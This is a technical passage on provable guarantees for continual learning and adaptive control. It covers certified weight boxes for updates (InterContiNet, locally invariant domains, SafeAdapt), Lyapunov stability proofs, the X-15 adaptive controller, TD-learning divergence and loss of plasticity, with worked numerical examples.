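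For projection methods and EWC, the relevant measurements are curvature and accumulated distance. The developer can estimate curvature by measuring the old loss at the current weights, after a proposed change $\Delta$, and after the opposite change. If these losses are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25, and $\Delta$ has length 0.1, the curvature $h$ is $(0.25 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.20)/0.1^2 = 10$. Starting from a minimum, a permitted loss increase of $\tau$ then allows a total distance of $\sqrt{2\tau/h}$, which is 0.1 for an increase of 0.05. The developer should measure this distance from the last fully tested version, because a limit on each update would let ten small steps add up to the change of 5 calculated above.

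The result is an estimate, because the curvature may be higher in another direction or further along the path. A proof needs a limit that holds for every set of weights within the permitted distance. Certified weight intervals are meant to provide such a limit.

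## Certifying a region of weights before the next update

A certified region is a set of weight values, each proved to give a model that meets a specification. Every later version of the model meets the specification as long as its weights stay inside the region, whatever data it learned from. The developer proves this once, before knowing what the updates will be.

1. Write the specification, the property that must survive learning, in a form that a program can check. For the warehouse robot it could be "detects at least 95 percent of hazards".
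2. Find a region around the trained weights and prove that every point in it meets the specification.
3. Train on the new task with any data and any algorithm.
4. After each training step, move weights that have left the region back to the nearest point inside it. This is called projection.
5. Once the model has learned the new task, find a region for that task as well, and from then on keep the weights in the intersection of the regions.

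The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. A box makes projection easy, because the program only has to clip each weight to its limits. Intersecting two boxes is also easy, because the program just takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each weight. The second step is hard because even a box for two weights contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can test them one by one.

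### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation bounds a network's outputs by passing lower and upper limits through it layer by layer. For example, suppose the network $f = w_2\cdot\text{relu}(w_1 x)$, where relu sets negative values to zero, has trained weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. The input $x = 2$ then gives an output of 6, and the output for this input must be at least 5 to meet the specification.

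Let the box be $w_1 = 1 \pm 0.1$ and $w_2 = 3 \pm 0.2$. Then

$$w_1x \in [0.9\times 2,\ 1.1\times 2] = [1.8,\ 2.2]$$
$$\text{relu}(w_1x) \in [1.8,\ 2.2]$$
$$f \in [2.8\times 1.8,\ 3.2\times 2.2] = [5.04,\ 7.04]$$

The lower limit is above 5, so the calculation certifies the whole box. If the first interval is $1 \pm 0.2$ instead, the hidden value can fall to 1.6 and the lower limit becomes $2.8 \times 1.6 = 4.48$, so certification fails.

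Suppose that training on a new task would move $w_1$ to 0.7 and leave $w_2$ at 3. The old output would then fall to 4.2. Because 0.7 is below the lower limit for $w_1$, projection clips it to 0.9, and the old output is 5.4.

For a given image, interval bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each class score across all networks in the box. If the lower limit for the right class is above the upper limits for all the others, every network in the box classifies that image correctly. The share of images that pass this check is the certified accuracy.

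The limits hold everywhere in the box, whereas the gradients that OGD stores are reliable only close to the weights at which it computed them. Small steps can't add up to a large change, because the limits don't move. If the developer projects the weights back into the box after every step, each intermediate version is certified too. An online learner may still show a stability gap, but its accuracy on the old task can't dip below the certified level.

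### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) presents InterContiNet, a training method built on this idea. For each task, the method first trains the centre of the box in the ordinary way, while keeping it inside the old box. It then holds the centre still, starts from the widest box that fits inside the old one, and shrinks it until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, the model reached 95.3 percent accuracy on the first task. With the fraction set to 95 percent, its accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5 percent.

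Each new box lies inside the previous one, so the method doesn't need to intersect them separately, but the room for learning shrinks as the weights move. If the old limits for a weight are 0.9 and 1.1 and the new centre is 1.05, the widest symmetric interval that fits is 1.0 to 1.1, half the old width.

Boxes also avoid the hardness result of Knoblauch and colleagues, which concerns acceptable sets of arbitrary shape. They do not solve the original problem, because a box covers only some of the acceptable weights and the method can therefore miss a solution that suits every task.

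Wołczyk and colleagues tested InterContiNet on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. When they told the network which task an image came from, InterContiNet averaged 98.9 percent accuracy and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) averaged 97.0 percent. When the network had to choose among all ten digits without that information, InterContiNet reached 40.7 percent and EWC 18.9 percent. A method without guarantees, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs, reached 49.4 percent. Training on all the digits together gave 98.5 percent.

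The certificates were much weaker for harder images. The chosen fraction was 80 or 90 percent on Split-MNIST but only 10 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that the researchers also split into pairs of classes. Guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore at most 10 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes. The measured average was 72.6 percent when the network knew the task, so most of its accuracy was not guaranteed. On the clothing pictures, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90 percent throughout training even with a fraction of 5 percent. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that this might not last under further training.

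The researchers also acknowledge that they compute the guarantees on training images, so new images that differ from these could cause losses that the certificate doesn't cover. The method also can't handle batch normalisation whose running statistics keep changing, because nobody can predict their future values. The experiments therefore used simpler networks without it. The researchers suggest freezing the statistics after the first task as one remedy.

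### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, separate the search for a region from the training that follows. Their specification is a function $\phi$ that scores a model on one example, with low scores being good. For instance, $\phi$ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An update mechanism $M$ takes the current weights $w$ and any new dataset $D'$ and returns a change to the weights. It is $\delta$-safe if

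$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(w + M(w, D'),\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } D'$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the old task's distribution. The definition covers data that an attacker has chosen. It requires nothing of the model's performance on the new task, so the updater that does nothing satisfies it whenever the starting model does.

A locally invariant domain is a connected set of weights that includes the current weights and in which the expected score stays at or below $\delta$ at every point. Any training algorithm becomes $\delta$-safe if the developer projects the updated weights into such a domain. The current weights alone form a valid but useless domain, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one they can find. They suggest that a guarantee made in advance could support the US Food and Drug Administration's route for planned changes to medical devices.

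The search for a large box $T$ uses a quantity called a Lagrangian:

$$L(T, \lambda) = \text{size}(T) + \lambda\,\big(\delta - \text{worst-case average of } \phi \text{ over } T\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for breaking the specification. The program runs a primal-dual search, alternating between adjusting the box to increase $L$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which goes up when the box breaks the specification and down when there is room to spare. In the two-weight example, the symmetric box with the largest area has half-widths of about 0.087 and 0.261. Its area is 14 percent larger than that of the box with half-widths 0.1 and 0.2, and its lower limit is exactly 5.

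Accuracy changes in jumps, so a gradient search can't optimize it directly. The search instead uses the average probability that the model gives to the right class, and the program computes the final certificate with true accuracy.

The largest box is not always the most useful. In the two-weight example, raising either weight only raises the output, so an asymmetric box could extend upwards without limit, but its infinite area would not help a new task that needs a smaller $w_1$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their boxes were still growing after 1,000 iterations, but those that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. They think the search then widens the limits of weights that hardly matter while keeping the important ones nearly fixed. Their program therefore saves several boxes during the search, certifies each one, and lets training on the new task use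 whichever fits best.

Replay data is the first of two kinds of extra data that can create more room. A developer who keeps old examples can compute a new box around the current weights that meets all the old specifications, instead of intersecting old boxes. The new box may extend beyond the original one, which helps learning, but the original guarantee then no longer applies and the safety claim depends on the new proof.

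The second is look-ahead data, a few examples of the task expected next. They show which weights that task will need, so the search can widen the limits for those weights and hold the others fixed. In a two-task test on Split-MNIST with 15 random seeds, average accuracy on the second task was 20 percent without look-ahead data. With it and 82.5 percent of the weights held fixed, average accuracy was 73 percent, although individual runs varied widely. With 95 percent held fixed, it was 7 percent or less. A wrong guess about the next task impairs learning but does not affect safety, because the program certifies the box against the old task either way.

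### Which data a certificate rests on

Interval bound propagation covers every network in the box, but only on the examples the developer gives it. A claim about new examples needs a margin for sampling error, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtain from Hoeffding's inequality. If 96 percent of 1,000 hazard images pass the check for the whole box, the developer subtracts 3.9 points, the same margin as for an ordinary test, and can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 92.1 percent of new hazard images from the same source would also pass. One correction covers every version in the box because each image passes or fails for the whole box. Testing many updates one at a time would need a correction for each.

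This works only if the examples were not used to choose the box. If a search widens the limits until a set of images only just passes, it has fitted the box to those images, and new images may fail more often.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for evaluation data held out from training and criticise InterContiNet for ignoring sampling error. But their pseudocode uses the same dataset for training and for the search for a region, and their formula for the final certificate averages over the same examples as the search. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the certificates are proofs about those examples only, and Hoeffding's inequality does not extend them to new ones. Setting aside another dataset and leaving it untouched until the region is final would fix this.

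A developer who saves ten boxes and may later use any of them needs a margin that covers all ten. With 10,000 examples, covering all ten raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.6 points. Replay can need a much larger margin, because the replay version of the algorithm draws 200 examples of each old task to recompute a box. With 200 examples, the margin is 8.7 points even if the examples are independent.

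### Which layers the experiments updated

On Split-MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated the whole of a small network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. They assigned the digits to tasks at random and averaged the results over 100 runs. When the network had to choose among all the digits, their method's accuracy was competitive with that of the methods that give no guarantee. InterContiNet's limits tended to collapse, leaving little room for new tasks.

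On Split-CIFAR10 they trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the first pair of classes. For later pairs they updated only the classifier on top and kept the rest of the ResNet fixed. The main text describes this classifier as the final linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a small network of its own. The certificate also requires the ResNet's normalisation statistics to stay fixed. In the version where every task is to decide whether the picture shows an animal, the method was more accurate than its competitors, but its certified accuracy was lower than their measured accuracy.

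The language experiments trained even less of the model. In the hate-speech experiment, five existing models from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies turned each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The researchers trained one linear layer on these embeddings with the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, certified a box for that layer, and then updated it on each of five other hate-speech datasets. The second experiment did the same for sentiment analysis, starting with English and moving to other languages. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than that of a comparison model trained with EWC and sometimes equal or better.

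The language models' weights never changed in these experiments, although the paper presents the experiments as fine-tuning of foundation models. The experiments are therefore evidence about certifying a small classifier that takes a language model's output as its input. They don't show that anyone can certify a box for the weights that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

The paper reports the certified levels for all four experiments only in graphs and calls the levels in the language experiments non-trivial. The table shows what each certificate covers.

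| Experiment | Weights that could change | Property certified |
|---|---|---|
| InterContiNet, Split-MNIST | Whole network | At least 80 or 90 percent of the training accuracy first reached on each old task |
| InterContiNet, CIFAR-10 | Whole network | At least 10 percent of that accuracy |
| Invariant domains, Split-MNIST | Whole small network | A minimum accuracy on each old task |
| Invariant domains, Split-CIFAR10 | Classifier on a fixed ResNet18 | A minimum accuracy on each old task |
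| Invariant domains, hate speech | One linear layer | A minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, averaged over the two classes |
| Invariant domains, sentiment | One linear layer | A minimum accuracy on English texts, averaged over the three classes |

(When InterContiNet knows the task, each task also has its own output layer, which has no box and doesn't change afterwards.)

All six properties are averages, so a certified 90 percent could still exclude every picture of a person lying on the floor. The technique doesn't require averaging. It checks each image separately, so a developer can list the images the model must always get right and accept only a box in which all of them pass.

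On two Split-MNIST tasks, training took 43 seconds with the certified region and 16 seconds without one. Searching for the region took 13 of the 43 seconds.

### Certified actions

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to agents that learn by trial and error. An agent's policy gives a probability to each action it could take in its current state. The developer supplies a function that labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A program can produce these labels from a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", so a person doesn't have to label every case by hand.

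A state is safety-critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. The specification requires the policy's most probable action to be safe in every safety-critical state of the old task. Anisimov and colleagues call the certified box a Rashomon set.

To search for a box, the program uses the total probability of the safe actions. If $m$ actions are safe and their total exceeds $m/(m+1)$, one of them must be the most probable action. For example, if two safe actions have a total probability above two thirds, at least one of them has a probability above one third, while each unsafe action is below one third.

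Below the threshold, the total probability of safe actions can rise even as the agent switches to an unsafe one. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 45 and 15 percent and an unsafe action has 40 percent. The agent chooses a safe action. If the safe actions change to 38 and 23 percent and the unsafe one to 39, the safe total rises from 60 to 61 percent, but the agent now chooses the unsafe action.

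The guarantee also assumes that the old task has a finite number of states and that every safety-critical state has a safe action. Because the program can then check every safety-critical state, the certificate needs no margin for sampling error, and the same states can be used both to find the box and to certify it. This makes the certificate stronger than the ones for images, as long as the labels are correct.

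The agent must also act greedily, always taking its most probable action. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, as many agents do during training, it may still take an unsafe one.

Anisimov and colleagues ran tests in two simulated worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes, and the second task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the second task moves the apples. The box covered the whole policy network, which had two hidden layers. The table compares ordinary training on the second task with EWC and SafeAdapt, using averages over random seeds. An episode is one attempt at a task.

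| Result after adapting to the second task | Ordinary training | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 lake, old task: critical states handled safely | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 4×4 lake, old task: safe episodes | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 4×4 lake, old task: goal reached | 0% | 30% | 90% |
| 8×8 lake, old task: critical states handled safely | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| 8×8 lake, new task: goal reached | 100% | 100% | 88% |
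| Apples, old task: critical states handled safely | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Apples, old task: safe episodes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper states ten seeds, but 88 percent is what seven successes out of eight would give.)

On the small lake, the agent acted safely in 88 percent of the critical states, but only 10 percent of its episodes were safe because its usual route passed through a state it now handled badly. In the apple world, the errors were off the agent's usual route, so every episode was still safe. Testing only whether episodes were safe would have missed the forgetting there.

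EWC ran with only one penalty strength, 5,000. A stronger penalty might have retained more, but it still wouldn't have given a guarantee. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only safety, so an agent could satisfy it by walking in a circle forever. On the small lake, one run in ten no longer reached the old goal.

A later method, CertAlign, aims to preserve the old behaviour itself. Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli tested it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (listed for ICML 2026). They report that it was the only adaptation method to preserve the old behaviour both provably and in practice, and that the agents could still learn. Lunar Lander's states include continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list them all. To judge the guarantee there, a reader needs to know whether it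 covers a sample of states or whole ranges of them.

### Depth and the room left to learn

One reason larger networks are harder to certify is that variation in the weights multiplies from layer to layer. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, where each weight can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, an input of 1 can produce an output anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59. Keeping the output within 10 percent of its original value requires limiting the variation in each weight to about 1 percent.

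The second is that interval bound propagation overestimates this variation, because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the right class scores $3h$ while the wrong class scores $2h$. The right class always scores higher. But its lower limit is 4.5 and the wrong class's upper limit is 5, so certification fails. The two limits come from different values of $h$, which can't both occur in the same network.

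An interval in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so early weights contribute most to the problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in sufficiently deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen while the last layers keep some freedom. They maintain that the method still applies to a model of any size, although useful guarantees for large models need careful design. One such design updates only the final layer, which makes the certificate easier to obtain but limits the system to learning what the fixed layers already represent.

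Anisimov and colleagues mention CROWN, a family of verification methods that could replace interval bound propagation and give tighter bounds on the network, though it requires more computation. Another option is to change the shape of the region. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, defines an ellipsoid of safe updates from the Fisher information, the measure of importance that EWC uses. The ellipsoid can allow large changes in directions that matter little. But the paper's formula for the damage relies on a second-order approximation, so the ellipsoid is an estimate of the safe region, not a certified one, unless the approximation error is bounded.

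Intersecting the boxes for different tasks leaves even less room for updates. If the first task allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second allows 1.05 to 1.3, the weight must stay between 1.05 and 1.1. The intersection can't be empty as long as the current weights meet both specifications, because both boxes contain those weights. But it may contain little else, in which case the system becomes the updater that does nothing.

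Wołczyk and colleagues answer that other methods run the same risk, since EWC's penalties accumulate and PackNet runs out of free weights. In their test of 20 tasks with five classes each, InterContiNet could still learn at the end and performed about as well as other methods that restrict the weights. They concede that very long sequences or very deep networks could leave no room for further learning, and that an attacker could design data to cause this.

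### Old tasks, new tasks and moving boxes

The proof covers the old task as it was when the developer collected the examples. The certified level doesn't apply to pictures taken under new lighting, where a certified detector can become less accurate, just as a frozen one can. The developer then needs fresh examples, and the best weights for the new lighting may lie outside the box.

Safety on the old task also does not guarantee safety on the new one. In the apple world, the original policy was provably safe on the first task. On the second, it completed every episode, but its average reward was −0.04. A safe apple gives a reward of 1 and a poisoned apple gives −1, so the agent had probably eaten a poisoned apple on the way. A developer who wants safety on both tasks also needs labels for the second task, and must certify a box for it before anyone relies on the agent there.

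A box prevents one kind of divergence, because no weight can grow beyond its limits, but it doesn't make the learning settle. In the earlier example of a single weight with the loss $w^2$ and a learning rate of 1.5, each step multiplies the weight by −2. With a box from −1 to 1, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −2, and projection returns it to −1. The next step takes it to 2, and projection returns it to 1. The weight keeps alternating between the two limits and never reaches zero, where the loss is lowest.

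## Keeping online updates from diverging

Clipping keeps weights finite, but the developer must know in advance roughly where good weights lie. Control engineers often lack this knowledge. For example, an aircraft's response to its rudder changes with speed and altitude, so an adaptive controller adjusts its own settings in flight, with no pause for testing. To prove that such a system stays bounded, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that does not increase as the system changes.

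### A Lyapunov proof for one controller

Let $x$ be a robot's distance from its planned path, and suppose it changes at the rate

$$x' = ax + u$$

Here $u$ is the correction that the controller applies and $a$ is a constant that nobody knows. If $a$ is positive, the error grows unless something corrects it. The controller applies $u = -kx$ and raises its gain $k$ for as long as there is any error:

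$$k' = \gamma x^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Substituting for $u$ gives $x' = (a-k)x$, so the error starts to shrink once $k$ exceeds $a$. To prove that this always happens, take

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2\gamma}$$

The first term grows with the error and the second with the distance between the gain and $a+1$, a value that would work well. The controller never needs to know $a$, which appears only in the proof. The rate of change of $V$ is

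$$V' = x\,x' + \frac{(k-a-1)\,k'}{\gamma} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-1)x^2 = -x^2$$

$V$ therefore never increases, so neither of its terms can exceed the starting value of $V$, and both $x$ and $k$ stay bounded. The integral of $x^2$ over all time is also finite, and since $x$ can't change arbitrarily fast, it must approach zero.

With $a = 3$, $\gamma = 1$ and a start at $x = 1$ and $k = 0$, $V$ begins at 8.5. The proof guarantees that the error never exceeds 4.1 and the gain never exceeds 8.1. In the exact solution, the error rises to 3.2 before it falls to zero, and the gain settles at 6.2. If the gain starts at 4 instead, it settles at 4.4. The final gain depends on the starting point as well as on the robot, so it is not an estimate of $a$ or of any other correct value.

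Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, analyse a more general version of this controller. They complain that many papers claim "global asymptotic stability" when they have proved something weaker. The proof above shows that the error approaches zero, but it gives no time limit that holds for all starting conditions. If the gain starts at exactly 3 and time is measured in seconds, an initial error of 0.001 takes 50 minutes to shrink tenfold, and an initial error of 0.0001 takes more than eight hours.

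### A disturbance that never stops

Suppose wind adds a constant push $d$, so that $x' = (a-k)x + d$. Then $V' = -x^2 + xd$, which is positive whenever $x$ lies between 0 and $d$, so the proof fails.

The gain now grows without limit. It could level off only if the error faded to zero, but with no error there is no correction, and the wind pushes the robot off its path again. Once the gain is large, the error is about $d/(k-a)$, and

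$$k - a \approx (3\gamma d^2 t)^{1/3}$$

With $\gamma = d = 1$, the gain is 14 above $a$ after 1,000 seconds and 144 above it after a million seconds, or about 12 days. Between those two times, the error falls from 0.07 to 0.007, so anyone who monitors only the error will miss that the gain is diverging. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports the same behavior in a simulation of a larger system, where the outputs stayed well controlled while the controller's four internal estimates grew without bound.

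A high gain does no harm in this simple model, but real motors and sensors respond with a delay. Charles Rohrs and three colleagues demonstrated the problem in the 1980s. In their best-known example, the designer's model of the plant (the system under control) is $x' = -x + 2u$, which is stable at every positive gain. The true plant also has fast internal dynamics that are hard to notice in slow movements, and a standard calculation shows that they make it unstable at any constant gain above 17.03.

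Their controller was more elaborate than the one above, but the simple one also fails on the same plant. With $\gamma = 1$, a constant push of 1 and an initial gain of zero, the error shrinks for about two hours while the gain rises to 17.03. Once the gain passes that value, an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second begins to grow, which increases $x^2$ and so raises the gain further.

The stability theorems don't apply to this plant because it violates their assumptions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first designs based on Lyapunov functions to 1966 and the first full stability proofs for several important types of adaptive controller to the end of the 1970s. It notes that those proofs held under some ideal conditions.

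### Dead zones, leakage and projection

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. The controller uses $k' = \gamma x^2$ only when $|x|$ exceeds a threshold $\Phi$. In the wind example, with $a = 3$ and $\Phi = 0.1$, the gain stops growing at about 13, where the remaining error falls inside the zone. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) states a result of this kind for a much wider class of systems. Karafyllis and Krstic analyse a dead-zone controller whose error eventually falls within a chosen limit for any bounded disturbance, however large. But a tighter limit can require a much higher gain. With $\Phi = 0.01$, the gain in the wind example rises to about 103, which would destabilise the plant of Rohrs and colleagues.

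Leakage pulls the gain steadily back towards zero:

$$k' = \gamma x^2 - \sigma k$$

The extra term makes $V$ shrink whenever it is large, so a bounded disturbance can no longer drive the gain to infinity. But the system, though provably bounded, can still lose what it has learned. As the error fades, the gain that the controller still needs leaks away until it falls below $a$, and the error grows again. With $a = 3$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the system settles at an error of 0.55 even without wind. Karafyllis and Krstic show that this remaining error is real and not a result of imprecise mathematics.

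Projection clips the gain to a fixed range, just as a certified box clips weights. A maximum of 10 would keep the gain below 17.03. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps the whole system bounded for a class of neglected dynamics, and calculates the permitted limits for the Rohrs example. The designer must still know enough about the plant to choose the range. For example, if the true $a$ is 12 and the maximum gain is 10, the gain stays bounded but the error grows without limit.

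None of these repairs makes the controller learn correct parameters. For that, the data must reveal them, a condition called persistent excitation. Suppose an estimator predicts an output as $\theta_1\varphi_1 + \theta_2\varphi_2$ from two measured signals and corrects its estimates after each error. If the two signals are always equal, the data reveal only the sum of the parameters, and the estimates (2, 3) and (0, 5) fit equally well. Persistent excitation requires the signals to vary enough, in every time window of some fixed length $T$, to expose an error in any combination of parameters:

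$$\int_t^{t+T} \varphi\,\varphi^{\top}\,ds \;\ge\; cI \quad\text{for some } c > 0 \text{ and every } t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Under this condition, and without noise, standard estimators approach the true values exponentially fast. A successful controller tends to violate the condition, because a system held at zero produces no informative data. Engineers sometimes add small test movements to restore the excitation, which reduces performance somewhat. Training only on a new task has the same weakness, since the new examples can't reveal errors in directions that matter only to old tasks.

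### The X-15

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how an adaptive gain performed in flight. The X-15 was a rocket plane whose control surfaces had almost no effect at the edge of space and a large effect in dense air. The system raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation at the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a set size. Pilots used it on 65 flights between 1961 and 1967. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA judged it superior to the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s.

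The method depended on detecting the oscillation. On two flights, large slow commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation. The gain rose past the critical value, and pitch control used up all the movement of the tail surfaces that also controlled roll, so the pilot briefly could not control the roll.

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. NASA's 1971 account says that the saturation problem recurred just after the aircraft recovered from a spin, and that the loss of damping let the motions continue until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. This supports a link between the adaptive controller and the accident, but not the claim that the controller alone caused it. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the controller "contributed to" the crash and traces the start of the sequence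 to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also points to power and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions. The accident involved a saturated detector rather than slow drift under a steady disturbance, but in both cases the gain passed a limit that the adaptation rule did not account for.

### Divergence in reinforcement learning

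An agent in reinforcement learning often estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. It multiplies the value of the next state by a discount factor, for which this field also uses the letter $\gamma$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With learning rate $\alpha$, reward $r$ and an estimate $v$ that depends on weights $w$, the update from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

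$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\,v(s') - v(s)\big]\,\nabla v(s)$$

Bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning are each useful, but together they can make this update diverge. Bootstrapping means learning from another estimate instead of waiting for the final outcome. Function approximation means that states share weights, so changing one estimate changes others. Off-policy learning means estimating the value of one behaviour from data generated by another, such as old logs.

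An example in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, needs only two states and one weight. The estimated values are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. The first leads to the second with no reward, and the data contain only that step. The update is then

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = w\,\big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, each step multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so $w$ grows about 2,200-fold in 100 steps. It grows because raising the first estimate towards its target raises the target by almost twice as much. If every reward is zero, the correct weight is zero, so each update moves the estimate further from the truth.

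A smaller learning rate only delays divergence here, although it would have prevented it in the earlier example with the loss $w^2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $w$ still grows about 2,900-fold in 1,000 steps. A target network, a common remedy that computes targets from an older copy of the weights, doesn't help here either. If the agent trains to convergence between refreshes of the copy, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.8 each time, and by a factor of 357 over ten refreshes.

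Removing any one of the three features stops the growth. Without bootstrapping, the agent would use the actual return of zero as its target, and $w$ would shrink by 10 percent per step. If each state had its own estimate, the first would settle at 0.9 times the second. On-policy data would also include the second state. If the episode ends there with no reward, its update multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\alpha = 0.6$, and a complete episode multiplies $w$ by $1.08 \times 0.6 = 0.65$. But if the data contain seven updates of the first state for every one of the second, the product is $1.08^7 \times 0.6 = 1.03$, and $w$ diverges slowly.

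John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that on-policy TD learning converges with probability 1 if the estimates are linear in the weights. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, a learning rate that shrinks on a suitable schedule, and a Markov process that keeps visiting all its states. An agent that keeps improving its policy violates the fixed-policy assumption, and one that learns forever at a constant rate violates the learning-rate assumption. They also give an example in which on-policy TD learning with nonlinear estimates diverges. For the basic algorithm with linear estimates, they bound the final error at $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error that any weights could achieve, which is a factor of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

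Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008 and 2009, follow the true gradient of an error measure, so they account for the target moving too. In the two-state example, the ideal version of such a step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.64\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $w$ shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size after 100 steps. For linear estimates, these methods converge even with off-policy data, given suitable learning rates and features that don't duplicate one another. For nonlinear estimates, later versions converge under further conditions, but may reach only a local optimum.

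Convergence is harder to guarantee for deep networks. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Matteo Gallici and colleagues, 2025) proves that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, can make off-policy TD learning converge without a target network. The proof requires a sufficiently wide network and a penalty on large weights. This improves on trial and error, but a developer must still check that a particular network is wide enough for the proof to apply. Even if the value estimates converge, the agent may no longer be able to perform a task it learned earlier.

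### Bounded weights and lost plasticity

A system can also stay bounded but stop learning. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta published the best-known experiments on this in *Nature*. In one, a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two classes of photographs apart. Accuracy was as high as 89 percent on early tasks and fell to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The researchers tested each task just after training on it, so the decline was not due to forgetting.

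As training continued, the networks' weights grew, more of their units stopped responding, and their internal features became less varied. Penalising large weights helped, but the researchers concluded that only methods that keep adding diversity to the network maintain plasticity indefinitely. Their method, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a very small share of little-used units to random weights. A limit on weights can't be enough, because a unit that has stopped responding can stay within it indefinitely.

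In the same year, Clare Lyle and colleagues traced the loss of plasticity to several separate mechanisms, and found that combining layer normalisation with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) worked well against them. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood proposed addressing both forgetting and the loss of plasticity by protecting useful weights and perturbing the others. Resetting units without this protection could cause forgetting, because a unit that the current task hardly uses may be essential to an earlier task.

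In *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) claim to prove, more generally, that a network's effective capacity deteriorates without limit if tasks keep changing, whatever the architecture and even if every weight update is bounded. Their experiments range from small networks to a language model with 134 million weights.

The theorems prove less than this suggests. They assume that every new task changes both the data and the loss by at least some fixed amount, so the total must grow with the number of tasks. The measure of capacity adds up losses over the task sequence. A network with the same small loss at every stage would deteriorate without limit by this measure, even if it learned the thousandth task as well as the first. The experiments of Dohare and colleagues are better evidence of lost plasticity because they measure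 performance on each new task directly.

### Virtual queues for forgetting

A stability proof can cover forgetting if the Lyapunov function includes the losses on old tasks. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (Shah, Arya and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using a technique from the control of communication networks, where engineers must keep queues of waiting data from growing without limit.

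Their method, COLD, keeps a few examples of each old task. Let $\hat R_k(w)$ now be the average loss on the stored examples of task $k$. For each old task, COLD maintains a number called a virtual queue, which it updates after learning task $t$:

$$Q_k[t] = \max\big\{\,Q_k[t-1] + \hat R_k(w_t) - \hat R_k(\tilde w) - \delta,\; 0\,\big\}$$

The reference weights $\tilde w$ are those of the previous model, and $\delta$ is a permitted rise in loss. A rise above $\delta$ lengthens the queue, while a smaller rise or a fall shortens it. When it learns the next task, the method minimises

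$$V R_t(w) + \sum_{k<t} Q_k[t-1]\,\big(\hat R_k(w) - \hat R_k(\tilde w) - \delta\big)$$

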